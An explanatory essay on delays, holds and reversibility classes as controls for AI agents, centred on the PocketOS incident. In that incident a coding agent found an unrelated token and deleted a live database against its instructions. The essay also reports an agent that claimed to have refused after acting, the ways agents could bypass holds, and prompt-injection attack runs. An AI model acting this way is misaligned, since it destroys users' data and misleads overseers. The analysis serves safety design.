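# Built-in delay as a safety control for autonomous AI agents

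## What a built-in delay is and how it can prevent harm

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, often many in a row without a person stepping in. It may edit files, run commands on a server, send messages or pay invoices. A built-in delay is any rule or mechanism that puts time between an agent's decision and its final effect. The idea is much older than AI. Shops keep cash in safes with time locks, consumer law gives buyers time to cancel certain contracts, and some nuclear strategists have long argued for de-alerting, which means reversibly changing nuclear forces so that they take longer to launch.

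AI agents act faster than people notice. One agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. Kostis Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, warns that when an agent makes a mistake "it might take hours (or days) to notice". Detection time is the time between an agent's harmful action and the moment someone who can stop or undo it notices. A delay much shorter than the detection time prevents little harm.

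Noticing a mistake late matters less with a chatbot than with an agent. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a person can discard a chatbot's wrong answer and nothing outside the conversation has changed, while an agent's mistake has lasting effects outside it that may be impossible to undo. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists money transfers, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, though a bank can sometimes recall a transfer and a backup may still hold the data. It seems better to define an irreversible action as one whose effects the people responsible cannot undo, and disclosing a secret is the clearest example.

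### Three forms of delay

Mandated latency is a fixed minimum time that must pass before an action may run. A time-lock safe, for example, opens ten minutes after the clerk enters the code, no matter what anyone says in the meantime. A similar rule for an agent would hold each payment for an hour after the agent requests it.

Staged commitment splits an action into steps (propose, check, commit) so that nothing takes full effect until the last step. People buy houses this way, with an offer, then a survey, then a binding contract. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a version for purchasing agents, meant to satisfy the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act. When an agent proposes an order of €50,000 or more, the system suspends the order for up to 600 seconds so that a manager can approve, change or refuse it. If nobody answers in that time, the system refuses the order.

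A reversible-action window is a set period after an action during which someone can still fully undo it. For example, a deleted file on a computer moves to the recycle bin at once, but its owner can restore it until the bin is emptied.

The "undo send" button in an email program is mandated latency with a cancel button, though it looks like a reversible-action window. The program holds the message for a few seconds before sending it. Once the message has been read, the sender can't make the reader forget it, and *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that the same is true of deleted public posts. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends describing undo by its consequences, because cancelling an agent's command does not remove data that someone has already copied. The paper also argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.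 A reversible-action window is therefore suitable for deleting a file that has a good backup, but disclosing information requires a delay beforehand.

Rate limits, off switches and bans also restrain agents, but they work differently from a built-in delay. A rate limit caps how many actions an agent may take in an hour, but each permitted action still takes effect at once, so a deletion is as final as it would be without the limit. An off switch stops everything the agent is doing, but only if somebody already knows of a reason to press it, and it doesn't undo completed actions. A ban prevents the agent from taking an action at all. This is the surest protection, but it often sacrifices the most usefulness. A ban on payments, for example, blocks the useful ones along with the bad ones.

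*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written in a personal capacity by two US Federal Reserve employees, gives a mathematical test of whether monitoring is enough to control an agent. In its model, an agent that has started to misbehave drifts towards a limit it must not cross, while monitors check on it at intervals. Control works if detection and reaction together take less time than the drift takes to reach the limit. In one example, a trading agent would breach its borrowing limit in 20 seconds. Monitors that check every tenth of a second detect the drift after about 3.5 seconds on average, which leaves plenty of time to react. By the same formula, monitors that check every 30 seconds would need more than seventeen minutes to detect it.

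If a payment becomes final the instant an agent sends it, no monitor is fast enough to stop it. Nagaraj and Lee prove that the probability of such an event is then the same under every monitoring policy, and that only a change in what the agent can do can lower it. They count a settlement delay, a confirmation step or a staged commit as such a change, because it creates an interval in which monitoring can work. The proof relies on the strong assumption that no intervention affects how often the agent attempts the fatal action. If an agent behaved strangely for ten minutes before making a bad payment, someone could switch it off in time, so the result holds strictly only for harm that comes without warning. A warning of nine seconds, however, would leave little time to intervene.

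### What can happen during the wait

A delay can prevent a bad action only if, during the delay, new information arrives, someone else reviews the action, or the actor's impulse passes.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which new information arrives after a system has approved a payment but before the money is sent. A $7,200 revision changes one of the recorded inputs, so the system must make a new decision and can no longer release the money under the earlier approval. If the system had paid as soon as it approved the payment, the revision would have come too late.

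Economists worked out the general theory for decisions about land. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate article, analysed what Henry called the irreversibility effect. When one option is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with the example of a forest that its owner can either keep or clear for farming, over two periods.

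Here is the forest with invented numbers. Farming earns 70 in each period, so clearing now earns 140. The standing forest earns 20 in the first period. In the second it earns either 200, if its plants turn out to be valuable, or 20 if they do not, with equal chances. An owner who must decide today, once and for all, compares 140 for clearing with 20 + 110 = 130 for keeping, and clears. But suppose the owner can wait one period and will by then know what the plants are worth. Waiting earns 20 now, then 200 if the news is good and 70 from farming if it is bad:

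20 + (½ × 200) + (½ × 70) = 155

Waiting is worth 15 more than clearing. The OECD chapter calls this difference the quasi-option value, and it exists only because clearing cannot be reversed and the owner will learn something.

Waiting has no advantage if the owner learns nothing in the meantime. The owner still expects 110 from keeping the forest in the second period and 70 from farming, so they keep it and end with an expected 130, which is 10 less than clearing at once would have earned. Similarly, if nobody will review an agent's action and no new information can reach the system before a hold ends, the hold only delays the work.

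Waiting can also be a mistake. The OECD chapter mentions climate policy, where delay avoids spending that can't be recovered but lets warming and its damage grow. Similarly, if an agent guarding a network detects an intruder copying files, a rule that makes it wait an hour before cutting the connection gives the intruder another hour to copy them.

*Metis AI* (2026) applies this theory to AI and concludes that systems built to maximise expected value will commit to irreversible actions too early. I doubt that this follows in general, because the 155 above is itself an expected value. An optimiser can act too early if waiting isn't among its options, or if it misjudges what it could learn by waiting. This is a narrower problem than a flaw in maximising expected value, though quite possibly a common one.

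A delay also gives someone else time to review the agent's planned action. Even if nothing has changed since the agent decided, the reviewer may know something the agent did not, such as that the "old" database is the one customers use. Waiting periods for gun purchases in the United States serve a similar purpose. According to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, they give police time to check whether the buyer is acting for someone who is not allowed to own a gun. They are also meant to let anger or despair pass, and researchers have tried to measure that effect.

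Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, studied laws that make a buyer wait, typically two to seven days, before receiving a handgun. Using every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014, they compared trends in gun deaths between states that adopted a wait and other states, allowing for background checks, poverty, alcohol consumption and other differences. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or some 36 a year in an average state. They again estimated a 17% reduction when they studied the Brady Act, a federal law that from 1994 to 1998 imposed a five-day wait on 19 states that had not chosen one. Homicides by other means did not rise significantly, so killers do not seem to have switched weapons. The result for suicides was weaker and did not hold up when the researchers allowed for a separate trend in each state.

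Estimates of the size of the effect differ. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates that, from the fifth year after a state introduces a waiting period, gun homicides are 0.99 times their expected rate, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.14, which excludes a fall of 17%. Andrew Morral, who leads the research organisation RAND's review of gun-policy studies, told Arnold Ventures that there is "moderate evidence" that waiting periods reduce both firearm suicides and total homicides. A reduction is therefore plausible, but the 17% figure is best read as one estimate among several.

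A delay probably would not work on software in the same way, because a language model does not get angry and then calm down. Given the same instructions and records on Thursday as on Monday, it will tend to propose much the same action, apart from the randomness in its output. However, the person giving the orders may be acting on impulse. Someone who tells an agent late at night to wipe a failed project might be glad of a hold until morning. Unlike the gun buyers, who apparently did not look for another weapon, an agent that finds one tool blocked may reach the same result through another.

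### How much harm a delay removes

A short formula puts these pieces together:

remaining harm = e × (1 − c · s · F(T))

Here e is the rate of harmful actions, say per day, c (coverage) is the share of them that pass through the delay instead of around it, and s is the probability that an attempted stop works. F(T) is the share of harmful actions that someone notices within the window T. It depends on detection time and never decreases as the window gets longer. A delay prevents a given harm only if the action goes through it, someone notices in time and the stop succeeds, so c, F(T) and s are multiplied together.

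In a hypothetical organisation, agents attempt 10 harmful actions a day, with c = 0.9, s = 0.95 and F(T) = 0.8. The product is 0.684, so the delay prevents about 6.8 of the ten and about 3.2 get through. Even if people noticed every error in time, so that F(T) = 1, about 1.5 harmful actions a day would still get through. A longer delay would not prevent these, because one in ten harmful actions is never delayed and one in twenty attempts to stop an action fails.

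The gain from a longer window also shrinks. If detection times follow an exponential curve with a mean of five hours (again an invention), the same c and s give these results:

| Length of window | Share of errors noticed in time | Harmful actions left per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2% | 9.9 |
| 1 hour | 18% | 8.5 |
| 8 hours | 80% | 3.2 |
| 16 hours | 96% | 1.8 |
| 24 hours | 99% | 1.5 |

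A five-minute delay prevents almost no harm here, and extending the delay from sixteen hours to twenty-four prevents very little more. At sixteen hours, the organisation would do better to find and close the route around the delay, which would reduce the remaining harm to about 0.9 (c = 1).

The formula is crude because it counts every harmful action as equally bad and treats coverage, noticing and stopping as independent, when the actions that bypass a delay may well be the ones nobody foresaw and nobody is watching for. It also leaves out the downsides of delaying harmless work and of acting late when speed is needed.

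F(T) may also differ between the forms of delay. In a reversible-action window, the action has already run, and people may notice its effects, such as a missing file, customers who cannot log in, or a complaint. Under mandated latency, the action has not run yet, so somebody has to read the pending request and see that it is wrong. People may therefore catch far more errors in the eight hours after a deletion than in the eight hours before it, unless they have time to read pending requests.

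### When reviewers cannot keep up

Suppose a system holds 1,000 actions each day and reviewers can read 200. Extending the hold from one day to two doubles the number of actions waiting at any moment, but reviewers still read only 200 a day. If they pick actions at random, and reading is the only way to notice an error, F(T) cannot exceed 0.2 however large T becomes. With the earlier values for the other terms, about 8.3 of the 10 harmful actions would get through.

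Human review can become too slow even before reviewers reach capacity. Besanson applies a standard result from queueing theory that when requests arrive at random, the average wait climbs steeply as arrivals approach capacity and grows without bound once they reach it. For one reviewer who can read 200 requests in an eight-hour day, the average wait is under three minutes at 100 requests a day, about 46 minutes at 190, and close to a full working day at 199. Besanson counts human review as ineffective once the expected wait exceeds the time within which someone can still undo the action. More careful reading lengthens the wait because, as *Queue & AI* (2026) shows, each extra minute spent on one AI output delays everything behind it.

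In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose a maximum review load per person. When requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Slowing the agents limits the rate of incoming requests, which a longer hold does not. Reid and colleagues would also sort requests by risk, so that automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and people review the irreversible or unfamiliar ones. If only 150 of the 1,000 daily actions need human review, the reviewers can read them all. The protection then depends on accurate sorting, because nobody reviews a harmful action that the rules class as routine.

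Overload can be hard to notice because tired reviewers may keep approving requests without a backlog forming. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known-bad requests into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. This lets an organisation measure part of F(T) under real working conditions.

Any such queue also needs a rule for requests that nobody reaches in time. If they run by default, the hold only postpones the harm. Besanson requires the system to refuse them by default. This is safer for irreversible actions, but if 1,000 requests arrive each day and people read only 200, the system would refuse the other 800, most of them presumably harmless.

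## A 48-hour hold on deletion: the PocketOS database

PocketOS, the company whose database an agent deleted in nine seconds, makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and fleets. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Railway already had a built-in 48-hour delay on deletions, but only for those made on its website. The agent didn't send its command through the website, so the deletion ran immediately.

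### What the agent did

On Friday 24 April 2026, the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS as a coding agent. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before making them in the live one. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent encountered a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details were not the ones the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a unit of stored data.

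To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and did not know that it could also be used to delete live data. The agent then sent one command, volumeDelete, to Railway's API (application programming interface), which programs use to give Railway instructions. The token was valid, so Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live database.

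When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked whether the live system used the same volume. That fits the facts, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what produced its action. The agent ran the deletion despite an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

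Crane was at the computer the whole time. He recalls in an interview with Judith Aquino (2026), *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he watched the nine seconds go by and then got texts because systems were going down. Within ten minutes he had alerted Railway's chief executive on X. That is a short detection time, but it is more than sixty times as long as the deletion took.

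The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

### The delay Railway already had

Soft deletion is a reversible-action window for stored data, during which the host takes the data out of use but keeps it for a set time. In March 2025, Railway began holding deleted projects (a project is a customer's whole set of services and data) for 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0230* (2025). Customers had repeatedly asked for deleted projects back, and Railway could not always help. During the 48 hours, a customer could undo the deletion or make it immediate. Railway extended the hold to single volumes that August, according to its *Changelog #0252*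 (2025).

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, published the steps. Abdelwahab works at Railway, and the account covers deletions made in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. A deletion there first joins a list of pending changes, and nothing happens until the customer deploys the list. Railway then checks that the person is an administrator and asks for a second login code if the account uses one. After that, the hold begins:

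1. The system writes a deletion time, 48 hours ahead, into the volume's record.
2. It emails the administrators so that they can intervene.
3. It waits until either a cancel signal arrives or the time runs out.
4. If someone cancels, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
5. If nobody does, it destroys the data on the disk.

If an error interrupts these steps, the system clears the deletion time and reports the failure, so a fault in the hold leaves the data intact.

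The simplified code Abdelwahab published has the opposite default at an earlier point. Before starting the wait, it checks for a delay flag, the user's identity and the change number. If any of these is missing, it deletes the volume immediately. Abdelwahab presents this as a way to support both direct cleanup and delayed deletion, and a host may have good reasons to want both. Neither Railway nor Crane has reported that the PocketOS deletion passed through this code, so the loss should not be blamed on it. The default is still risky, because a caller that doesn't request a delay doesn't get one. If the code instead held every deletion unless the caller proved it was routine cleanup, a missing detail would delay the deletion.

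### Two routes to the same deletion

The case comes close to a natural experiment because Railway gave customers two ways to delete the same kind of volume, and only one had a delay. Deletions made in the dashboard took 48 hours to become final. Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that deletions made through the API were immediate and that customers could not undo them. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had long relied on the API to carry out any valid command at once. The entry for deleting a volume in Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* did warn that the loss would be permanent.

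In the earlier formula, coverage was zero on the route the agent took, so the length of the hold made no difference. If the hold had covered the API, Crane would have needed about ten minutes to notice the deletion and would have had 48 hours to cancel it. Even a one-hour hold would probably have been enough. According to a support reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), Railway freezes a volume during the hold, so the rental firms' systems would probably still have gone down. But an administrator could have restored the data that afternoon by following a link in an email.

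Another customer had encountered the same gap in the hold eleven days earlier. On 13 April, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) reported a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer used the volumeDelete command to remove one, but deleted the volume that held the company's live data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, not to those made through the API. The final outcome is unclear because the customer later marked a duplicate request, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, as solved without explaining why.

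The post does not mention an AI agent, so the missing delay seems to have been as dangerous when a person picked the wrong volume as when a program guessed. It also shows that Railway's support staff knew about the missing delay before the agent deleted the database. When Crane reported the deletion, the chief executive answered that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

Typed commands were a third way around the hold. In *ACCIDENTAL CLI DELETION*, a business owner posting as vitalife360dental described deleting a whole project, including a live database, from the command line. Railway replied that such deletions skipped the hold and were permanent. In *My claude code deleted the whole project, is it possible to recover*, thwu1 (2026) wrote that an agent had also deleted their project on 10 April, and that they never received the email that starts a recovery.

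Comparing losses through the dashboard and the API would mix the effect of the hold with the effects of other differences. The dashboard also had the list of pending changes, the administrator check and the second login code, which would have stopped some mistakes before the hold began. The users differed too, since people use the dashboard while scripts and agents mostly use the API.

Even without that comparison, the PocketOS loss is strong evidence for a narrower conclusion, that a delay needs to cover every route to deletion. Railway's delay was many times longer than the time it took to detect the loss, but it failed because the deletion bypassed it. The incident doesn't give an error rate, which would require knowing how many deletions agents made on Railway and how many were mistakes. Those numbers can't be taken from Railway's support forum either, because customers who have lost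 a business's records have much more reason to post there than those who can restore a volume with one click.

### Recovery and a wider hold

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway seems to have used what Abdelwahab calls "disaster backups", copies it keeps at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster. Crane had believed that every recent backup was gone because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the agent's command had also deleted the backups' records, so the backups looked unavailable in the dashboard.

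The deletion was therefore reversible, but this was of little use on Saturday morning, when nobody at PocketOS knew it. Other customers could not count on the same recovery. In May a Railway employee told gcerdas16 (2026), in *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, that the company keeps no snapshots after the 48 hours. This seems inconsistent with Railway keeping offsite backups for every customer, unless it discards them quickly or reserves them for its own emergencies. Crane's post had also spread widely on X and the forum Hacker News, and the attention may have helped PocketOS get its data back. With a hold, a customer can undo the deletion without depending on the host's engineers.

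Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would now stay recoverable for 48 hours, and gave an agent's deletion of a live database as the reason. Abdelwahab wrote more broadly that "all deletes now soft delete for 48 hours". Railway also began to delay the deletion of backups. Otherwise, a customer who noticed a problem on the second day might have had the volume but no earlier version of it.

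A narrower token might have prevented the loss without any delay. Crane complains that every Railway token gave complete control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to one project or one environment, but concedes that its website did not make the choice obvious. A token that worked only in the staging environment could not have deleted the live database. But a limited token does not prevent mistakes within its limits, such as an agent deleting the wrong volume in a project it is allowed to change. A hold would still give someone the chance to undo those mistakes.

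### Routes that stayed open

The wider hold appears to have worked for volumes. In August, customers who had deleted volumes through the API and the command line found them still in storage during the 48-hour hold.

On 18 June, seven weeks after the change, whoszsubham deleted a live project while clearing out empty duplicates from the command line (*Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, 2026). The project held the records of an app that online merchants were using. Railway's support replied that deletions through the command line or the API were immediate and permanent, and that the hold applied only in the dashboard. This contradicts Abdelwahab's "all deletes". Most likely, Railway had changed the command for deleting a volume but not yet the one for deleting the project that contained it. When sungkhum asked about the fix in *Any changes to protect database backups from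 volume delete?*, Railway replied that it had updated the one command the agent had used. Railway may since have closed this route too, because the notes to a later version of its command-line program describe project deletion as scheduled.

Railway had opened that route itself in January, ten months after it started to hold project deletions in the dashboard. It added a command for deleting projects in an update that also offered instructions to help coding agents use its service (Railway, 2026). Railway said it wanted customers to be able to do anything from the command line that they could do in the dashboard, but the new command did not include the dashboard's delay. Coverage can fall in this way whenever a developer adds a route without connecting it to the hold, even if nobody weakens the delay itself.

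The system does not treat every destructive action as a deletion. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported replacing a database volume by accident on 7 May. Support replied that a link in an email would restore the old volume if the customer had deleted it, but that nothing could be done if the customer had wiped it, meaning erased its contents and kept the volume. Similarly, an agent with the database's password could delete every table inside a volume without triggering the hold, because the volume itself would still be there. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes a separate tool the company offers for such errors. The tool continuously archives a database's changes so that the owner can return the database to an earlier moment, but the owner has to turn it on beforehand.

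For other customers, the hold worked but was too short. One of them, gcerdas16, had deleted a project containing a client's online shop and could date the deletion only to "between May 7-10". By the time gcerdas16 asked for help, the 48 hours had passed and Railway had destroyed the data. Several companies allow more time. Replit, which makes a coding agent, keeps deleted databases for seven days, as Matt Palmer (2025) announced. The database company Neo4j gives customers 30 days to restore a deleted project, according to its *Delete and restore projects*. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash that covers deletions through the dashboard, the API and the command line. However, the hosting company Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that deleting a volume through its API cannot be undone.

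Roboflow's users can also empty the trash immediately, just as Railway's users could force the deletion of a project. Both options are convenient for a person who is sure, but they also let an agent with the right permissions get around the delay by issuing a second command. An agent cleaning up after itself might well do this, since emptying the trash looks like part of the job.

Restoring deleted data does not remove whatever deleted it. In *Help! prod project accidentally deleted*, aqlong had a live project restored one morning and lost it again the same day. An automatic cleanup script in the staging environment shared a token with the live system and deleted any project missing from its own list. A hold gives people time to find such a cause, but they have to find it before they restore the data.

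### What the hold costs

Railway customers cannot end the hold on a volume early. This keeps an agent from skipping the hold, but it also makes people wait when they meant to delete the volume. In May 2026 a customer on Railway's free plan deleted a service and wanted to install a fresh copy. As the customer explains in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, the old volume still counted towards the plan's limits, so Railway refused the new installation. The customer was told that users could not force the deletion. An earlier customer, ddsna, had reported in *Volume limit applied on <10 volumes* that deleted volumes counted towards a limit of ten, and Railway fixed that problem. A host can avoid much of this inconvenience by not counting held data towards a customer's allowance, but it then has to store that data for free.

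The way to recover deleted data also has to be easy to find. In July a team deleted a development database that it was still using, and noticed the mistake while the volume was on hold. Instead of following the link in the email, the team tried to attach the volume to a running service. The command reported success and the volume's status read "Ready", but nobody could open the files, and the team lost the data.

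The opposite confusion arose in August. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes deleting a leftover 116-megabyte volume that cost about two cents a month. A message confirmed the deletion, but the volume still appeared in the list. meirelon concluded that the command had failed and tried several other methods, including attaching the volume to a new service and deleting that. These attempts were unnecessary because the first had already put the volume in its 48-hour hold. meirelon suggested that the message should read "queued for deletion — retained for 48h".

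Days later, a Railway customer made the same mistake and tried six methods of deleting a volume before asking staff to destroy it (alfer-svg, 2026, *Detached volume cannot be deleted*). The same project contained a live database on a volume with almost the same name, which the customer had to ask staff not to touch. An agent that received the same misleading message might also keep trying stronger commands, and could do so much faster than a person.

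## Which agent actions can be undone

Railway's 48-hour hold could protect a volume because the data stayed on the disk until the hold ended. Other actions take full effect at once. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, nobody can take it back, however long the window is. An organisation that relies on a reversible-action window therefore has to work out beforehand which of its agents' actions can be reversed.

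### Five classes of action

In November 2026 Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi published a scheme for this in *Can You Undo It?* They sort each call to a tool by how fully the people responsible could recover from it:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a file | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The people responsible can bring back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
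| R2, compensable | A further step, at a known and limited cost, gives an acceptable result | Creating a database table | Ask first, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing access rights | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending private data to an outsider | Never act alone |

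An action's class depends on the details of the call as well as the tool, since the same database tool may read one row or delete a thousand. A call with several effects takes the class of the worst one. An unclassified tool normally counts as R4, the opposite of the default in Railway's published code.

Exact restoration is possible only if someone recorded the full prior state, the responsible party can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Even an audit log with every old value doesn't help a person who lacks permission to restore them. The PocketOS deletion was probably R3 on this scheme, because only Railway's engineers could restore the data.

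The system has to record the prior state before the agent acts. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for parallel agents in which each tool registers a way to reverse a change before making it. If an agent replaces a server's configuration, for example, the system can put the old one back. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps a log of file changes so that its user can undo them with one command. The log covers only changes made through the agent's own tools, so it would presumably miss a file deleted by a script that the agent started. Waghmare and Sufi let a saved copy move an action to a less strict class only if the system confirms the copy first.

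### Why disclosure is different

Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4 because people can't be made to forget what they have read, and no local exception can lower that class. They are less strict about side effects. If editing a document also sends a notification, they classify the action by the edit alone, though they concede that this boundary needs clearer guidance. A notification that quotes the edited text could disclose as much as an email.

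Passwords and keys can stay exposed after they are removed from shared code. The usual command for reversing a change, git revert, leaves the secret in the project's history, according to GitHub's *Prevent data leaks*. Even rewriting the history does not remove it from other people's copies. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) traced leaks in add-on packages for agents. After the researchers reported the leaks, 107 repositories removed the exposed credentials, but the credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies.

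Revoking or replacing a leaked password makes the leaked copies useless, and GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* tells owners to do this first. This limits future harm but doesn't restore secrecy, and it works only if the owner acts before someone uses the password. A patient whose medical record leaks has no such remedy, because they cannot replace their medical history.

### How the classes performed on recorded runs

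Waghmare and Sufi also built a registry of 536 tools, with 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4, the least reversible class. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance, and they do not measure how often agents take irreversible actions. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the registry and 67 were stricter. Only one of the 31 tools in R1, the restorable class, kept its label. The review was not independent, but it suggests caution about claims that an action is fully restorable.

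The classification must also run outside the agent, before the call. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, found cases where an agent took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

To see what such a gate would catch, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material that the agent read. The attack reached its goal in 47 of these, and in 29 of the 47 the researchers could link the result to a particular action. They compared several rules for when to pause and request approval:

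| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval (of 29) | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

Once the agent has read any data, the session guard treats every call that could carry data to an outside destination as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes opening a web page, because an agent can leak a secret by putting it in the URL.

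The guard's perfect score depends on that treatment of web reading, which is sensible but accounts for all 11 of the extra attack actions caught. When Waghmare and Sufi counted a web visit as an ordinary read, the guard caught 18, the same as the simpler rule. Catching the extra 11 took only nine more approval requests, but either rule interrupts harmless work about 1.6 times per run, and people may not read each request carefully. Nobody approved or refused anything in the replay, and the researchers don't claim a reduction in real-world harm.

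### When others have built on the change

Restoring even a good backup can cause damage if someone has used the data since the agent changed it. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a simulated colleague change another paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This removed both the agent's edit and the colleague's work in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to decide.

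Databases had the same problem. After an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it, dropping the table erased the row too. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so the undo would have passed a test that only compared the database with its starting state. The result was worse with Git, a program that records versions of code, because the standard way to undo the latest commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and kept the agent's.

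The aim in these cases is selective undo, which *Baseline* (2025) defines as producing the result that would have followed if one operation had never happened but all the later ones had. This is hard when later operations depend on the one being undone. If an agent enters a wrong price and a colleague then sends twenty invoices that use it, correcting the price still leaves twenty wrong invoices.

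*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 300 changes to an agent's own tools and settings could each be undone without losing a second, legitimate change made afterwards. Restoring a full copy of the earlier state always failed because it also erased the second change. Restoring only the parts the first change had affected worked in all 300 cases when the second change was elsewhere, but in only 159 when both changes affected the same part.

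Sah and colleagues also found that a model's own undo instructions are unreliable. They asked a model for 600 such changes, each with a procedure for reversing it. Of the 478 changes that worked, 197 (41%) had a procedure that did not reliably restore the earlier state.

Actions tend to get harder to undo as time passes. *A Security and Performance Driven Architecture for Cloud Data Centers* (2020) found this in tests of a database under attack. When the system took longer to detect a malicious transaction, more transactions came to depend on it, and recovery took longer.

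This changes the earlier formula, in which s, the probability that an attempted stop works, stayed fixed at 0.95. Suppose instead that s starts at 0.95 and decays exponentially with a time constant of 20 hours as other people build on the change. With detection times averaging five hours, as before, and coverage of 0.9, the share of harmful actions that a window of T hours reverses is:

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 × (1 − e^(−T/4))

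The new factor, 0.8, accounts for errors that are discovered too late for a clean undo. With a 24-hour window, about 3.2 of 10 harmful actions a day now remain instead of 1.5, and a longer window barely lowers that number. The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold wherever people keep working on data that an agent has changed.

Freezing the deleted data, as Railway does, avoids much of this problem. If work must continue, the person restoring the data should at least know what the undo will affect. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface that previews which steps a rollback would restore or replay and marks the effects it cannot automatically make up for.

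### Looking for a way back before acting

Researchers studied reversibility before language-model agents became common. In Leave no Trace (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents to avoid states from which they could not reliably return. Krakovna and colleagues later proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for cutting off states it could otherwise have reached.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, apply the idea to calls that agents make to tools. POLAR is a program that looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse an action before it allows the action:

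1. A person who knows the field writes rules stating what reverses each tool's effects, under what conditions and at what loss.
2. When an agent proposes a change, POLAR checks those rules against the current records and tries to assemble a complete reversing sequence.
3. It scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal keeps the confidence that the rule's author gave it, a compensating step loses something for costs such as a cancellation fee, and an irreversible effect scores 0.
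4. The whole sequence receives the score of its weakest step. If that is below 0.80, or no complete sequence exists, POLAR refuses the action.

A sequence whose steps score 1, 0.99 and 0.855 would therefore pass with 0.855. Adding one irreversible step would reduce the score to 0, regardless of the other steps' scores.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. With the airline, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest did worse. With the shop, five of the six did worse. One of them, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and POLAR blocked 150 of its attempts to return delivered goods. Customers probably wanted many of those returns. Reversibility indicates how much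 care an action needs, but not whether the action is correct.

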